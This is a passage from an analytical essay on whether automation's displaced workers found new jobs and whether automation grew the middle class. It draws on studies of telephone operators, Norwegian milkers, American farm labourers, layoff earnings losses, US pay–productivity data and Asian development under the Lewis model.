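Later entrants did much better. After a switch, the share of women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, while the share with any job rose by 0.03 points. The best estimate is that other jobs fully replaced the lost ones. But the second figure has a standard error of 0.43, so its 95% range runs from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9. That range just includes the 0.66-point fall that would be expected if no other jobs had replaced the lost ones.

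Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.51 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.81 points, typists and secretaries by 0.52, and beauty parlour workers by 0.12. Because shares of the employed always add up to 100%, these figures show where later entrants worked but not whether all of them found work. Those aged 21 to 25 often became secretaries, at pay similar to an operator's. Those aged 16 to 20 more often waited on tables, and the average pay of their occupations fell by about 2%.

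Dial service gave customers little extra income to spend, which matters for premise 2, which credits new jobs to the income that automation adds. Telephone companies usually raised their rates when they installed dial, and Feigenbaum and Gross calculate that dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone per year. They conclude that these new jobs arose because employers found new uses for young women whom the telephone company no longer hired. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not previously employed secretaries in the same city. A doctor, for example, might have begun to hire a stenographer to take notes on patients.

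They reach this conclusion partly by elimination. If employers had taken on the extra women only because they were cheap, pay would have fallen. It did not clearly fall, though the wage data are consistent with a change of up to 10% in either direction. Comparing cities also misses anything that affected all of them equally, such as spending by AT&T's shareholders across the country. Still, the case suggests that a local labour market can absorb later entrants even when automation adds little to productivity.

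In cities where the first years of the Great Depression were most severe, employment among young women fell after the switch to dial telephones, and it fell more where the slump was deeper. Cities that relied heavily on manufacturing also adjusted less well, perhaps because factories there mainly hired men. Telephone operators were also favoured in some respects. AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940, and young white women could enter occupations closed to many others.

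### Milking machines in Norway

On Norwegian farms, women traditionally did the milking, and young unmarried women often did it for wages. One person could milk seven or eight cows an hour by hand, and by 1964 one person could milk thirty in a milking parlour with eight stations. Norway lifted import restrictions on farm equipment in 1951. The number of milking machines rose from 6,357 to 39,924 during the decade, and men usually operated them.

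*Gender-Biased Technological Change* (Ager, Goñi and Salvanes, 2023) covers about 380,000 women from rural municipalities who were aged 16 to 25 in one of five farm-census years between 1930 and 1970. Norwegian registers give everyone a personal identifier, so the researchers could follow women through marriage without relying on family trees. The final version, published in January 2026, covers about 725,000 men and women, according to the American Economic Association's *Technological change and the transformation of women's work in the twentieth century* (2026).

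The registers do not record who lost a job to a machine, so the study measures exposure by place and date:

exposure = dairy cows per farm in 1929 × milking machines per farm when the woman was 16 to 25.

Machines mattered more in districts with more cows. The study compared women born in the same municipality at different times, after removing changes that affected everyone born in the same year. The table shows the long-run differences associated with one standard deviation more exposure, as estimated in the paper's 2023 version.

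| Outcome later in life | Difference | Relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Worked in farming | −2 percentage points | −20% |
| Moved to a city | +0.8 points | +2% |
| Completed upper secondary school or more | +0.5 points | +3% |
| Had a high-skilled job, among those outside farming | +0.4 points | +3% |
| Position in the income distribution | up almost 1 percentile | |

The effects are small partly because they average over every woman from the municipality, including those who would never have worked as milkers. Ager and colleagues found no sign that women from dairy districts were already leaving farming faster in 1900 and 1910, before the machines came. They also accounted for tractors, which spread at about the same time.

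#### Early losses

The gains took more than a decade to appear. Norwegian tax records begin in 1967, so the researchers could trace yearly incomes from the start of working life only for women who turned 16 in 1970. In the 2023 version, which follows 8,935 of these women, those from highly exposed municipalities had incomes 26% to 36% lower in the first three years. After ten years there was no clear difference, and after twenty their incomes were about 25% higher. In the published version, which measures income by rank, each additional machine per farm lowered women's incomes by 4 to 13 percentile ranks during the first five years, and the reversal began later, around year 15.

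Some of the early loss in income came from time spent at school, which may raise income later. More importantly, a girl of 16 in 1970 was a later entrant, or at most had just begun work. The larger sample includes women in their early twenties, who may already have been milking for several years, but nobody older than 25. Historians report that unmarried sisters and aunts who worked on family farms also lost their role. The study does not follow women who lost it in middle age, so it is weak evidence about workers with long experience.

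#### Why losing a job could raise income

Ager and colleagues explain the gains with a model in which moving to the city is costly. A woman moves only if

(1 − *c*) × city pay > farm pay,

where *c* is the share of her city pay that the move costs her. The cost includes training, and also the loss of family and neighbours who would help in hard times. Suppose she can earn 100 on the farm and 120 in the city, and *c* is 25%. The city job is worth 90 to her, so she stays. A milking machine then reduces her farm pay to 80, and she leaves.

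| | Before the machine | After the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Farm pay | 100 | 80 |
| City pay | 120 | 120 |
| City pay less the cost of moving | 90 | 90 |
| Where she works | Farm | City |
| Recorded income | 100 | 120 |
| What the job is worth to her | 100 | 90 |

Her recorded income has risen by 20%, so an economist with tax data would count her as better off, but by her own reckoning she has lost a tenth. The model implies this loss because anyone who leaves only after farm pay falls must have preferred the farm at the old pay. The conclusion changes if she had stayed because of something she was glad to be rid of, such as a custom that daughters stay at home, or because she underestimated life in the city. Ager and colleagues do think the machines broke up old gender norms. Economists cannot distinguish these possibilities using income data alone.

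The gains also depended on the jobs and schooling available in the cities. Norway's economy was growing by about 4% a year, and teaching, child care, social services and office work were expanding. Many of these jobs required more schooling than a village offered. Exposed women were more likely to move to towns with a university or college, and fewer left if their home municipality had one. Young men had less reason to go, since they could still find work in fishing, forestry and construction.

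The women's children benefited too, but only slightly. A one-standard-deviation increase in the mother's exposure raised her child's chance of completing upper secondary school by 0.3 percentage points and the child's income rank by about a fifth of a percentile.

### Tractors and farm labourers

American farms are a harsher case. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, estimate that by 1960 tractors were saving at least 3.44 billion hours of work a year compared with horses. For the years up to 1944, they use the Department of Agriculture's estimate of 1.7 billion hours, nearly half of which farmers had spent looking after the animals. For 1944 to 1959, they add 1.74 billion hours, including time saved on animal care. This assumes that tractors accounted for three-quarters of the labour saved in ploughing and other work before the harvest, and for none of the labour saved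 in harvesting. More generous assumptions would raise the addition for 1944 to 1959 to 2.65 billion hours.

At 2,000 hours a year per person, the lower total equals the work of 1.72 million people. By this cautious estimate, the tractor, perhaps the most important machine in modern farming, directly explains only 27% of the fall in farm employment since 1910. Saving labor also did not necessarily mean dismissing workers. A farmer who bought a tractor might lay off a hired man, or manage without a son who had already left for Detroit.

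French (2022), in *Essays in Labor Economics*, followed the workers themselves through linked censuses. More than 30% of working-age American men had an agricultural occupation in 1910, when usable tractors were coming onto the market. Counties that bought more machinery may have differed from others in many ways, so French needed something that affected purchases of machinery but not workers' prospects directly. He used the ruggedness of farmland, measured from differences in elevation every ten metres, because large machines work poorly on broken ground. Rugged counties had been no less productive per farm worker in 1900, but by 1920 they had fallen behind. Mechanisation predicted from ruggedness had no effect on the occupations of people outside farming, which suggests that the method captures farm machinery and not general prosperity. (Boone and Wilse-Samson had taken a similar approach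 in 2021, with a quite different measure of ruggedness, to study how the Depression affected regions with different levels of mechanisation.)

French found that mechanisation pushed hired labourers out of agriculture, and disproportionately into jobs that paid less than those people leaving farming usually took. These effects persisted. Farmers were not significantly more likely to leave, and output per worker in their counties rose. Farmers' children from the more mechanised counties earned more outside agriculture as adults than their peers elsewhere, while the children of labourers who had left farming earned less.

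To estimate the overall gains and losses, French fitted a model of how people choose occupations to these results. In the model, the new technology left 16% of workers worse off over their lifetimes, and their losses equalled 11% of its total benefit. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions as well as on the data, but the linked records also show large gains overall and lasting losses for a minority.

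The children of Norwegian women and of American labourers thus fared differently after their parents were pushed off the land. Timing is one likely reason, since the Norwegian children came of age during a long boom, while French measured the American children's wages in 1940, after a decade of depression. The studies also cover different groups. French singles out hired labourers who left, while the Norwegian sample contains all women from a district, so losses among the poorest families could disappear in the average.

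#### Cotton pickers

Cotton-picking machines spread through the American South after the Second World War, and hand-picking almost vanished. Planters may have bought machines and dismissed the pickers, or pickers may have left for better-paid work in the cities and forced planters to buy machines. Employment in the fields would fall equally either way, so wages are a better guide to which happened. Pickers' wages should have fallen if planters dismissed them and risen if they left for city jobs.

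Peterson and Kislev (1986), in *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect*, attributed most of the decline to higher wages elsewhere. Grove and Heinicke (2003) reopened the question in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, which covers 1949 to 1964. Probably some workers left for better wages and others lost their work to the machine. One family might have left Mississippi in 1950 for a factory job in Chicago, while another stayed until the planter no longer wanted it. Only the second was displaced by the cotton picker, so putting both families in the same category would either overstate the machine's harm or hide it.

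### Earnings after a layoff

Economists can measure losses much more precisely for recent decades, because they have earnings records for millions of workers. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993), the standard reference, uses Pennsylvania records from the 1970s and 1980s to study people who had worked for the same employer for at least six years and left when the firm was shrinking sharply. Several years later, they still earned about 25% less per year than they otherwise would have. Losses were large even for those who found new jobs in similar firms.

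Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, added up such losses over twenty years, discounting later years at 5% a year. They studied American men who lost jobs they had held for at least three years in mass layoffs. Men laid off when national unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings, compared with 2.8 years for those laid off when it was above 8%. For a man who had earned $50,000 a year, those losses would be $70,000 and $140,000.

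These figures measure losses from mass layoffs, which may follow a recession, foreign competition or bad management, although they are often quoted as losses from automation. Losses from automation may be larger, because a bookkeeper whose employer goes bankrupt can look for another bookkeeping job, which is no use if software has taken over bookkeeping. They may also be smaller, because an employer that automates may move staff to other tasks or let their numbers fall gradually as people retire.

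Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, used online job advertisements to measure how much the skills employers wanted in each occupation had changed. They attribute 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. Workers who lacked the skills required for new jobs in their old occupation moved to occupations that paid less for the skills they had. Technology can therefore increase the earnings lost after a layoff even if it did not cause the layoff.

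In *Automatic Reaction*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2019) studied Dutch firms that spent heavily on automation. Workers who had been there for at least three years lost roughly a tenth of one year's earnings over the following five years. That is far less than Davis and von Wachter's figure, but it is an average over all these workers, including those who kept their jobs. If one worker in fourteen lost 1.4 years of earnings and the others lost nothing, the average would also be a tenth of a year. The small average is good news about the typical worker in an automating firm, but it does not show that workers who lost their jobs had small earnings losses.

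### Conditions for recovery

A strong labour market has the most consistent support of the conditions that separate good outcomes from bad. The effect of the same telephone technology on young women's employment depended on how badly the Depression had hit their city, and the cost of an American mass layoff roughly doubled when unemployment was high. Each comparison covers one country and one kind of event, so it is more convincing than the contrast between booming Norway and depressed America. These findings also qualify the optimistic view of later entrants, who can lose too if they start looking for work in a slump.

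The effect of age is harder to interpret. Older operators were much more likely to stop working, and Feigenbaum and Gross cite Danish research by Anders Humlum in which older workers bear most of the harm from industrial robots. Yet Jacobson and his co-authors found that losses depended only slightly on age. Everyone in their sample had at least six years with one employer, which may explain the difference. Long-serving workers lose earnings when displaced because they have experience that other employers do not pay for, and the telephone operators with the most of this experience were usually the oldest. By this reasoning, a man of 50 who had recently changed jobs might lose less than a woman of 32 who had been an operator since she was 18.

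Schooling and the ability to move often worked together. Norwegian women gained because they could reach towns where colleges trained them and employers hired them. Workers with mortgages, small children or elderly parents cannot move as easily, and mid-career workers have fewer years to earn back the cost of training. The other work available nearby also mattered. Telephone operators could already write legibly and deal politely with callers, so they could take up office work with little retraining, at least in cities with offices. In the tractor cases, ownership also mattered. Farmers and their labourers lived in the same counties and faced the same machines, but the farmers could profit from them.

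These conditions tended to occur together, so three historical cases cannot show how much each one mattered, but they do show that premise 2 is too broad. Later entrants usually found work when the economy was growing, although some of it paid less than the jobs lost. Many incumbents also found work, often at lower pay. For operators over 25, the evidence is against the claim that most of those who lost their jobs found another.

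## What made the Western middle class grow

Telephone operators and farm labourers could lose their work while most families around them grew richer. Premise 4 is about those families. It supports the argument only if the Western middle class grew and automation was a major cause of that growth.

### Fixed bands and moving bands

Whether the American middle class has grown since the 1970s depends partly on the income band used to define it. A relative band moves with the median income, while an absolute band stays at the same purchasing power.

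Pew Research Center (2024) defines the middle class relative to the median, as people whose household income is between two-thirds of the median and twice the median, adjusted for household size. Rose and Winship (2026), in *The Middle Class Is Shrinking Because of a Booming Upper-Middle Class*, use a range that is fixed in real terms. Their "core" middle class consists of families with the equivalent of about $67,000 to $133,000 a year for a family of three, in 2024 dollars. The two studies cover almost the same half-century, though Pew counts people and Rose and Winship count families.

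| | Below the band | In the band | Above the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative band, 1971 | 27% | 61% | 11% |
| Relative band, 2023 | 30% | 51% | 19% |
| Absolute band, 1979 | 54% | 36% | 11% |
| Absolute band, 2024 | 35% | 31% | 35% |

(Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.)

By both measures, the middle class shrank and more people ended up above it. The results differ for the poorer group, which grew slightly by the relative measure but shrank by more than a third by the absolute one. In Pew's data, real income rose by 55% for lower-income households and by 60% for middle-income households. Suppose the median is $60,000, so the middle-class band starts at $40,000, and a family has an income of $41,000. If the median then rises by 60%, the start of the band moves to $64,000. If the family's income rises by 55%, to $63,550, the family falls below the middle class even though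 its real income is $22,550 higher.

Rose and Winship's main result holds up under several checks. When they counted only the earnings of families headed by someone aged 25 to 54, the share below the core middle class still fell from 49% to 32%, so pensions and benefits do not explain the decline. They found a similar pattern in wealth between 1989 and 2022 (*The Shrinking Middle Class and Booming Upper-Middle Class*, 2026). The change in the size of the middle class depends more on how the class is defined. With bands chosen to match the classes Americans place themselves in, the middle class grew from 31% to 40% of families. At the 5th percentile, recorded income fell by 8%, though the survey leaves out non-cash benefits, which have grown.

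The absolute measure is the better guide to living standards, but relative income also matters because families compete for some goods. A family that wants a house near a good school has to outbid other families, whose incomes have also risen. Even by a relative measure, the middle class can shrink because households move up. The Economic Strategy Group's *Is the Decline of the Middle Class Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) defines the middle class as households with 75% to 200% of the median income, and finds that it fell from 51% of households in 1980 to 43% in 2018, mostly because households moved above that range.

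The choice of band also affects what productivity growth can explain. If every income doubles, many people cross a fixed line, but the share of people in a relative band stays the same. A relative middle class grows only if incomes move closer together. American incomes rose and moved closer together in the middle of the twentieth century.

### Pay and output since 1910

Economists cannot trace median income reliably back to 1910. Goldin and Katz (1999) explain in *The Returns to Skill in the United States Across the Twentieth Century* that the 1940 census was the first to collect data on wages and schooling. Evidence for earlier years therefore comes from particular occupations, industries and places.

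The gap between high and low wages narrowed abruptly in the 1940s. According to *The Great Compression* (Goldin and Margo, 1992), men at the 90th percentile of pay earned 4.3 times as much as men at the 10th in 1940 and 2.9 times as much in 1950, a fall in the log wage gap from 1.45 to 1.06. Pay gaps narrowed between men with different levels of education and experience, and also among men with the same education and experience. The overall gap widened a little in the 1950s and 1960s and a great deal after 1970. Among white men, it had returned to its 1940 level by 1985, according to the paper's working version.

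*The Productivity–Pay Gap*, by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stronger unions, compares output per hour with the hourly pay of production and nonsupervisory workers since 1948. These workers make up about 80% of the private workforce. Pay includes benefits, and both series are adjusted for inflation. The table gives average annual growth from the first quarter of each year listed to the first quarter of the next year listed.

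| | 1948–1973 | 1973–1995 | 1995–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 3.11% | 0.78% | 1.61% |
| Typical hourly pay | 2.68% | −0.15% | 1.00% |

Typical pay nearly doubled in the 25 years before 1973. Over the next 22 years it fell by 3%, although output per hour rose by 19%. Pay then grew again, but more slowly than output per hour. Since 1973, output per hour has risen by 95% and typical pay by 32%.

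Family incomes did better than hourly pay. In Rose and Winship's data, median family income rose by 39% between 1979 and 2024, or by 52% after adjusting for shrinking family size. Median household income reached $87,460 in 2025 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States*, 2026). That was the highest since the series began in 1967 (*U.S. Median Household Income Hits Record $87,460*, 2026), but only 2.5% more than in 2019 (CBS News, *Americans' incomes hit a record high in 2025*).

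### Explanations for the mid-century rise

#### Productivity growth

Rising output is the simplest explanation for rising pay. Cass (2019) calculates in *Automation Is Not What's Hurting Workers* that American productivity rose by 99% between 1947 and 1972. Men's median income rose by 86%, and the share of the population working was the same in 1972 as in 1947.

Automation seems to have been rapid between 1947 and 1972. Manufacturing had 6.8 production workers for every manager in 1947 and 3.2 in 1972, while its total employment grew from 14.3 million to 17.7 million. Between 1993 and 2018, when pay grew slowly, the ratio fell only from 2.6 to 2.3. Cass concludes that American workers have suffered from too little automation. The ratio is an indirect measure, since it also falls when firms hire more managers, but the figures show that fast automation does not always hold pay down.

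They do not explain why ordinary workers received so much of the extra output. If both men's pay had grown at the same rate, the better-paid man would still have earned 4.3 times as much as the other, so something else narrowed the gap.

#### The war

During the Second World War, American employers needed the permission of the National War Labor Board for most pay rises, and the board approved them more readily for low-paid workers. Goldin and Margo attribute part of the wage compression to the war and the board. But employers were free to restore the old pay differences after the board closed at the end of 1945, and they largely did not do so for another 25 years. Wage controls can therefore explain how the compression began better than why it lasted. Goldin and Margo attribute much of the compression to rising demand for unskilled labour while the supply of educated labour was growing quickly.

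#### Schooling

The share of young Americans who finished high school rose from about 9% in 1910 to about half by 1940. Better-educated workers could produce more, which raised average income, and their growing numbers lowered the premium that employers had to pay for education.

Economists often describe the second effect as a race between schooling and technology:

ln(educated pay ÷ other pay) = [*D* − ln(educated workers ÷ other workers)] ÷ σ.

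Here *D* stands for employers' relative demand for educated workers, which new technology may raise, and σ measures how easily employers can substitute between educated workers and the rest. Suppose σ is 1.6 and the number of educated workers doubles relative to the rest. Their relative pay falls by 35% if *D* stays the same, but does not change if technology raises *D* by the logarithm of 2, about 0.69.

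Goldin and Katz found that the return to schooling was high around 1915 and had fallen by 1939, before the war. This is good evidence that schooling was narrowing pay gaps independently of wartime controls. It also complicates any simple account of how automation affected pay, because the same machines could have widened the gap if fewer children had stayed at school. Schooling cannot be the whole explanation, since pay also converged among men with the same education.

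#### Unions

Unions could explain some of that convergence, because they bargain for standard pay rates that vary little between workers. About a third of American employees belonged to a union at the peak in the mid-1950s. *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (Farber, Herbst and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs membership from opinion polls that began in 1936. At mid-century, union households were less educated than others, but their incomes were roughly 10% to 20% higher than those of similar non-union households. Unions therefore raised the incomes of people who would otherwise have been lower in the income distribution.

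To test whether unions caused the fall in inequality, Farber and colleagues also compared states where the wartime board's policies and a 1935 law protecting unions had increased membership by different amounts. They concluded that unions account for a significant share of the fall between the mid-1930s and the late 1940s. Part of the board's effect came through unions, so it is harder to determine how much each cause contributed to the compression.

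#### Scarce labour

Workers can ask for higher pay when employers are short of staff. American unemployment fell from about 15% in 1940 to little more than 1% in 1944, and low pay rose fastest over the decade. A similar pattern appeared between 2019 and 2024, when the real wages of the lowest-paid workers rose by 15.3% and those of workers in the middle by 5.8%, according to *Wages, Inequality, and the Roots of America's Affordability Crisis* (Shierholz and Bivens, Economic Policy Institute, 2026). Between 2007 and 2012, when unemployment was high, the two groups' real wages fell by 2.1% and 1.5%. The recent gains stopped when the labour market weakened, and *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled* (Gould and Fast, 2026) reports that low-wage workers' real pay fell by 0.3% in 2025.

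Restricted immigration is a less convincing cause. Congress imposed tight quotas in 1921 and 1924, and the foreign-born share of the population fell from about 15% in 1910 to 5% in 1970. Yet wages were still very unequal in 1940, after more than fifteen years of restriction. The quotas may have helped narrow wage gaps once the war created a shortage of workers, but they did not narrow them by themselves.

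#### Women's paid work

A second wage can lift a family into the middle class even if nobody's hourly pay rises. This effect was more important after 1973 than before. Goldin and Margo's figures and the 86% rise in median income that Cass reports are for men only, so women's entry into paid work cannot account for either.

Between 1979 and 2023, men's median hourly wage grew by only 6% to 25%, depending on the price index, while women's grew by 56% to 83%. Rose and Winship stress that much of the increase in women's earnings came from better-paid jobs rather than longer hours, and that men's rising wages would have raised family incomes anyway. Both points are fair, but income statistics include all of a mother's new salary and leave out the cooking and child care she used to do, so they overstate how much better off a family becomes when she takes a job.

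### The gap after 1973

Productivity and ordinary pay stopped rising together after 1973, which suggests that productivity growth alone is not enough to raise pay. Economists disagree about why the two diverged.

#### Bargaining power

The Economic Policy Institute attributes the gap to policies that weakened workers' bargaining power. In Shierholz and Bivens's example, a firm with 100 employees loses about 1% of its income if one post stays empty for a month, while a household with one earner loses nearly all of its income if that earner is out of work. Employers can therefore pay less than a worker is worth to them, unless the worker can easily find another job or a union bargains for everyone. Strong unions also push up pay at other firms, which have to match union rates to keep their staff.

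If typical pay had kept up with productivity since 1979, it would now be 43% higher. Shierholz and Bivens estimate that excessive unemployment may explain nearly a third of the gap that opened between pay and productivity from 1979 to 2019. They attribute about a quarter of the gap since 1979 to the decline of unions and 10% to 15% to trade with poorer countries. The federal minimum wage also lost 35% of its purchasing power between 1979 and 2025.

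Most of the gap between productivity and typical pay reflects money that went to higher-paid employees, such as executives, doctors, lawyers and bankers, rather than to owners of capital. According to Shierholz and Bivens, average pay has risen by about 76% since 1979 and typical pay by just under 30%. This divergence accounts for almost 80% of the gap, and the falling labour share accounts for the rest. *US workers' share of GDP at an all-time low* (McGeever, 2026) reports that the labour share had reached a record low by early 2026.

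#### How large the gap is

Some economists think the gap between pay and productivity comes mostly from how it is measured. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objects that many comparisons leave out benefits such as health insurance, count output that only replaces worn-out equipment, and use different price indexes for pay and output. For example, if output and total pay both triple in dollars while the prices of what firms sell double and consumer prices rise 2.2 times, real output appears to grow by 50% and real pay by only 36%, even though workers receive the same share of output as before.

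After making its own corrections, the Heritage Foundation finds that productivity rose by 100% over forty years and average compensation by 77%, and it attributes most of the difference to measurement problems. Shierholz and Bivens give a similar figure for average pay, 76%. The two sides differ mainly in whose pay they compare with productivity. Average pay includes the pay of chief executives, so it cannot show whether a typical worker's pay kept up. The Economic Policy Institute's series also includes benefits and subtracts the cost of worn-out equipment.

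The objection about prices is stronger when applied to how much living standards rose. Rose and Winship's estimate of the rise in median family income increases from 52% to 79% with a price index that Winship developed. The measurement critics therefore have a good case that ordinary Americans gained more than the usual figures indicate, but not that they kept pace with those at the top.

#### Whether pay still responds

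Productivity can still affect pay even when there is a gap between them. Greenspon, Stansbury and Summers (2021) call a growing gap between the levels of pay and productivity "divergence", and use "delinkage" only when faster productivity growth no longer speeds up pay growth at all.

Stansbury and Summers (2017), in *Productivity and Pay*, tested for delinkage by asking whether American pay grew faster in the years when productivity did. In simplified form, they estimated

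pay growth = *a* + *β* × productivity growth + the effect of unemployment,

using three-year averages. If *β* is 1, an extra percentage point of productivity growth brings an extra point of pay growth. If it is 0, pay does not respond. The table shows their main estimates, with standard errors in brackets.

| Measure of pay | Years | *β* |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1975–2015 | 0.73 (0.16) |
| Production and nonsupervisory workers | 1975–2015 | 0.53 (0.19) |
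| Average | 1975–2015 | 0.74 (0.14) |
| Average | 2000–2015 | 0.40 (0.14) |

Pay can respond strongly to productivity growth and still grow more slowly than productivity. Suppose each percentage point of productivity growth adds 0.73 points to pay growth (*β* = 0.73), while other forces subtract one point every year. With productivity growth of 1.5%, pay grows by about 0.1%. With productivity growth of 2.5%, it grows by about 0.8%. Pay lags productivity in both cases, but workers are better off in the second. By 2018, Stansbury and Summers expected faster productivity growth to raise median pay nearly one for one.

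The Economic Policy Institute's *New paper on pay-productivity link does not overturn EPI findings* replied that some of the results weaken substantially with small changes to the unemployment variable. Stansbury and Summers' estimate for median pay also falls to 0.33 if they compare pay only with productivity in the same year, though their other versions range from 0.65 to 1.00. The evidence against a complete break between pay and productivity is strong, but it is uncertain whether typical workers receive half of an extra percentage point of productivity growth or all of it. The regressions also do not distinguish automation from other sources of productivity growth.

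#### Technology

The technology account holds that computers and robots themselves changed who gains. In the formula for the race with schooling, they raised *D* faster than colleges produced graduates. In the task model, they took over work that middle-paid people used to do. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022) provides the strongest evidence. It compares groups of workers by age, sex, education and other traits. Groups that had specialised in routine tasks in industries that automated quickly saw their wages fall relative to those of other groups. These relative declines account for 50% to 70% of the change in the American wage structure over four decades.

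The Economic Policy Institute rejects this view. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024), Bivens and Zipperer blame weaker institutions instead, and at an event in May the Economic Policy Institute (2026) repeated that technology mostly determines how fast an economy grows, while policies and institutions determine who benefits. The institute's estimates for unemployment, unions and trade add up to roughly 70% of the pay gap. These estimates measure a different outcome from Acemoglu and Restrepo's, so the totals are not strictly comparable, but it is hard to believe that each set of causes was separately responsible for most of the change. The causes more likely overlap. For example, a threat to automate a factory hurts its workers more if they have no union.

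Stansbury and Summers tested whether technological progress drives the gap between productivity and pay. If it does, the gap should widen fastest when productivity grows fastest. They found no such pattern in the ratio of average to median pay, and little in the labour share except after 2000. The Economic Policy Institute's data show a similar result. Between 1973 and 1995, when productivity grew slowly, pay fell behind by about 0.9 percentage points a year. After 1995, productivity grew twice as fast, but pay fell behind by only 0.6 points a year.

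The test assumes that technology which hurts workers also raises productivity quickly. So-so automation displaces workers for only a small saving, so it doesn't raise productivity quickly. The results are therefore strong evidence against the idea that highly productive machines hurt workers, but much weaker evidence against the idea that so-so automation did.

### France

French firms could buy the same computers and robots as American ones, but income growth was more evenly shared in France. In *Income Inequality in France, 1900–2014* (2018), Garbinti, Goupille-Lebret and Piketty estimate that average pre-tax income per adult grew by 35% between 1983 and 2014, with gains of 31% for the poorer half of adults and 27% for the next 40%. In *Distributional National Accounts* (2018), Piketty, Saez and Zucman put the average gain in the United States between 1980 and 2014 at 61%, with gains of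 1% for the poorer half and 42% for the next 40%.

France had technologies similar to those in the United States, but its gains were spread much more evenly. Collective agreements in France cover nearly all employees, and the minimum wage is far higher relative to typical pay. This supports the institutional account, but French unemployment was about 10% in 2014, against 6% in the United States. The American upper-middle group also gained more than its French counterpart, even though it gained less than the American average. The American figures are themselves disputed. Rose and Winship cite estimates by Auten and Splinter in which inequality rose less, particularly after taxes.

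### Necessary but not sufficient

Measured by absolute income, the middle class could not have kept growing without productivity growth. Redistribution can raise the median income only as far as the average, and only once, whereas typical American pay nearly doubled in the 25 years after 1948. But productivity growth was not enough on its own, since typical pay fell between 1973 and 1995 while output per hour rose by 19%. Family incomes did better than typical pay, mainly because women earned more. Government also helped. According to the Economic Strategy Group, middle-class income has grown by 39% since 1979 before taxes and transfers and by 57% after them.

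If the middle class is defined by relative income, productivity growth was neither necessary nor sufficient for it to grow. Pay gaps could have narrowed in the 1940s without any productivity growth, and after 1971 the middle class shrank by this measure even though output per hour roughly doubled.

Premise 4 is therefore true as a description, since large parts of the American population did share in economic growth, more fully before 1973 than afterwards. It is weaker as evidence about automation, because automation accounted for an unknown share of that growth. Schools, unions and the demand for workers strongly affected how widely the gains spread.

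## What made the Asian middle class grow

In Asia, incomes rose faster than they ever had in Europe or America, and the rise began while about half or more of the population still farmed. Optimists therefore treat Asia as a second proof that new jobs absorb people displaced by technology. The consulting firm McKinsey, for example, cites the third of China's workforce that left farming between 1990 and 2015.

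| | Farm share of employment | Growth of output per head | Poverty or middle-class measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 49% (1950) to 19% (1970) | about 8% a year | About nine in ten people called themselves middle class in 1970s polls |
| South Korea | 63% (1963) to 18% (1990) | nearly 7% a year | Absolute poverty fell from about 41% (1965) to 10% (1980) |
| Taiwan | 45% (1966) to 13% (1990) | nearly 7% a year | The richest fifth had 5.3 times the income of the poorest fifth in 1964 and 4.2 times in 1980 |
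| China | 60% (1990) to 28% (2015) | about 9% a year | People living on $10 to $20 a day rose from 3% (2001) to 18% (2011) |
| India | 63% (1991) to 46% (2015) | 4% to 5% a year | The same band rose from 1% (2001) to 3% (2011) |

The farm shares come from national statistics and, for India, from the International Labour Organization. Pew Research Center produced the figures for the $10 to $20 band. The Korean and Taiwanese growth rates for 1966 to 1990 are from *The Tyranny of Numbers* (Young, 1994). At those rates, output per head grows about fivefold in 24 years. The Japanese polls are the weakest evidence, because people with very different incomes call themselves middle class.

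Poverty fell even where a middle class was slow to appear. The World Bank estimates that the share of Chinese people living on less than $1.90 a day fell from 66% in 1990 to under 1% in 2015. In India, the share below a similar line fell from 16% to 2% between 2011–12 and 2022–23, while nearly half of all workers were still on farms.

So the descriptive claim in premise 4 holds for Asia, more clearly than for the United States. Whether the causal claim also holds depends on why people left farming.

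### Surplus labour and the Lewis model

The standard account is *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour* (Lewis, 1954). In a crowded country, a small farm may support six people when four could do the work. Two can leave without reducing the harvest if the others work harder. Lewis saw the same surplus among dockers, street traders, servants and office messengers. A factory could hire as many such people as it wanted by paying more than they lived on at home. He put the gap at 30% or more, partly because towns cost more to live in and partly because factory work was more regimented.

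Factory owners make a profit on each worker and spend it on equipment for more workers. Suppose a person earns 100 a year on the farm or 130 in a factory, and produces 200 in the factory. Each factory job then yields a profit of 70. If equipping a new job costs 350 and owners reinvest all their profit, factory employment grows by 20% a year. In the table, the country starts with 100 factory workers and has 500 more people whom the farms can spare.

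| Year | Factory jobs | Wage | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 130 | 7,000 |
| 5 | 249 | 130 | 17,400 |
| 9 | 516 | 130 | 36,100 |
| 10 | 600, though employers want 619 | rising | depends on the new wage |

For nine years, no factory worker gets a pay rise. Workers gain only by moving to the factory, which raises their pay from 100 to 130, and all further gains go to profits. In the tenth year the spare labour runs out and employers have to bid against each other for workers. Economists call this the Lewis turning point. They usually date it to about 1960 in Japan and the 1970s in South Korea, but disagree about China, where most proposed dates fall between 2004 and 2010.

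Wages can also rise before the surplus of farm labor runs out. If farmers become more productive and keep the gains, factories have to offer more to attract them. In Lewis's account, Japan's farm productivity doubled between 1880 and 1910, but landlords and tax collectors took a large part of the gain, which held down factory wages and provided money for investment. In his model, productivity growth without wage growth is a normal stage that can last for decades.

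In Young's figures, labour's share of manufacturing income rose from about 50% in the late 1960s to 57% in the late 1980s in South Korea, and from 56% to 61% in Taiwan. In the surplus-labour model, the share going to profits rises while the surplus lasts, so these figures suggest that labour was already becoming scarce.

Lewis also briefly considered automation. Marx had argued that machines would keep adding to the pool of idle labour. Lewis rejected this "on empirical grounds", because investment had shrunk the pool. In his model, a labour-saving technique raises profits, as any other technique does, and the profits pay for new jobs.

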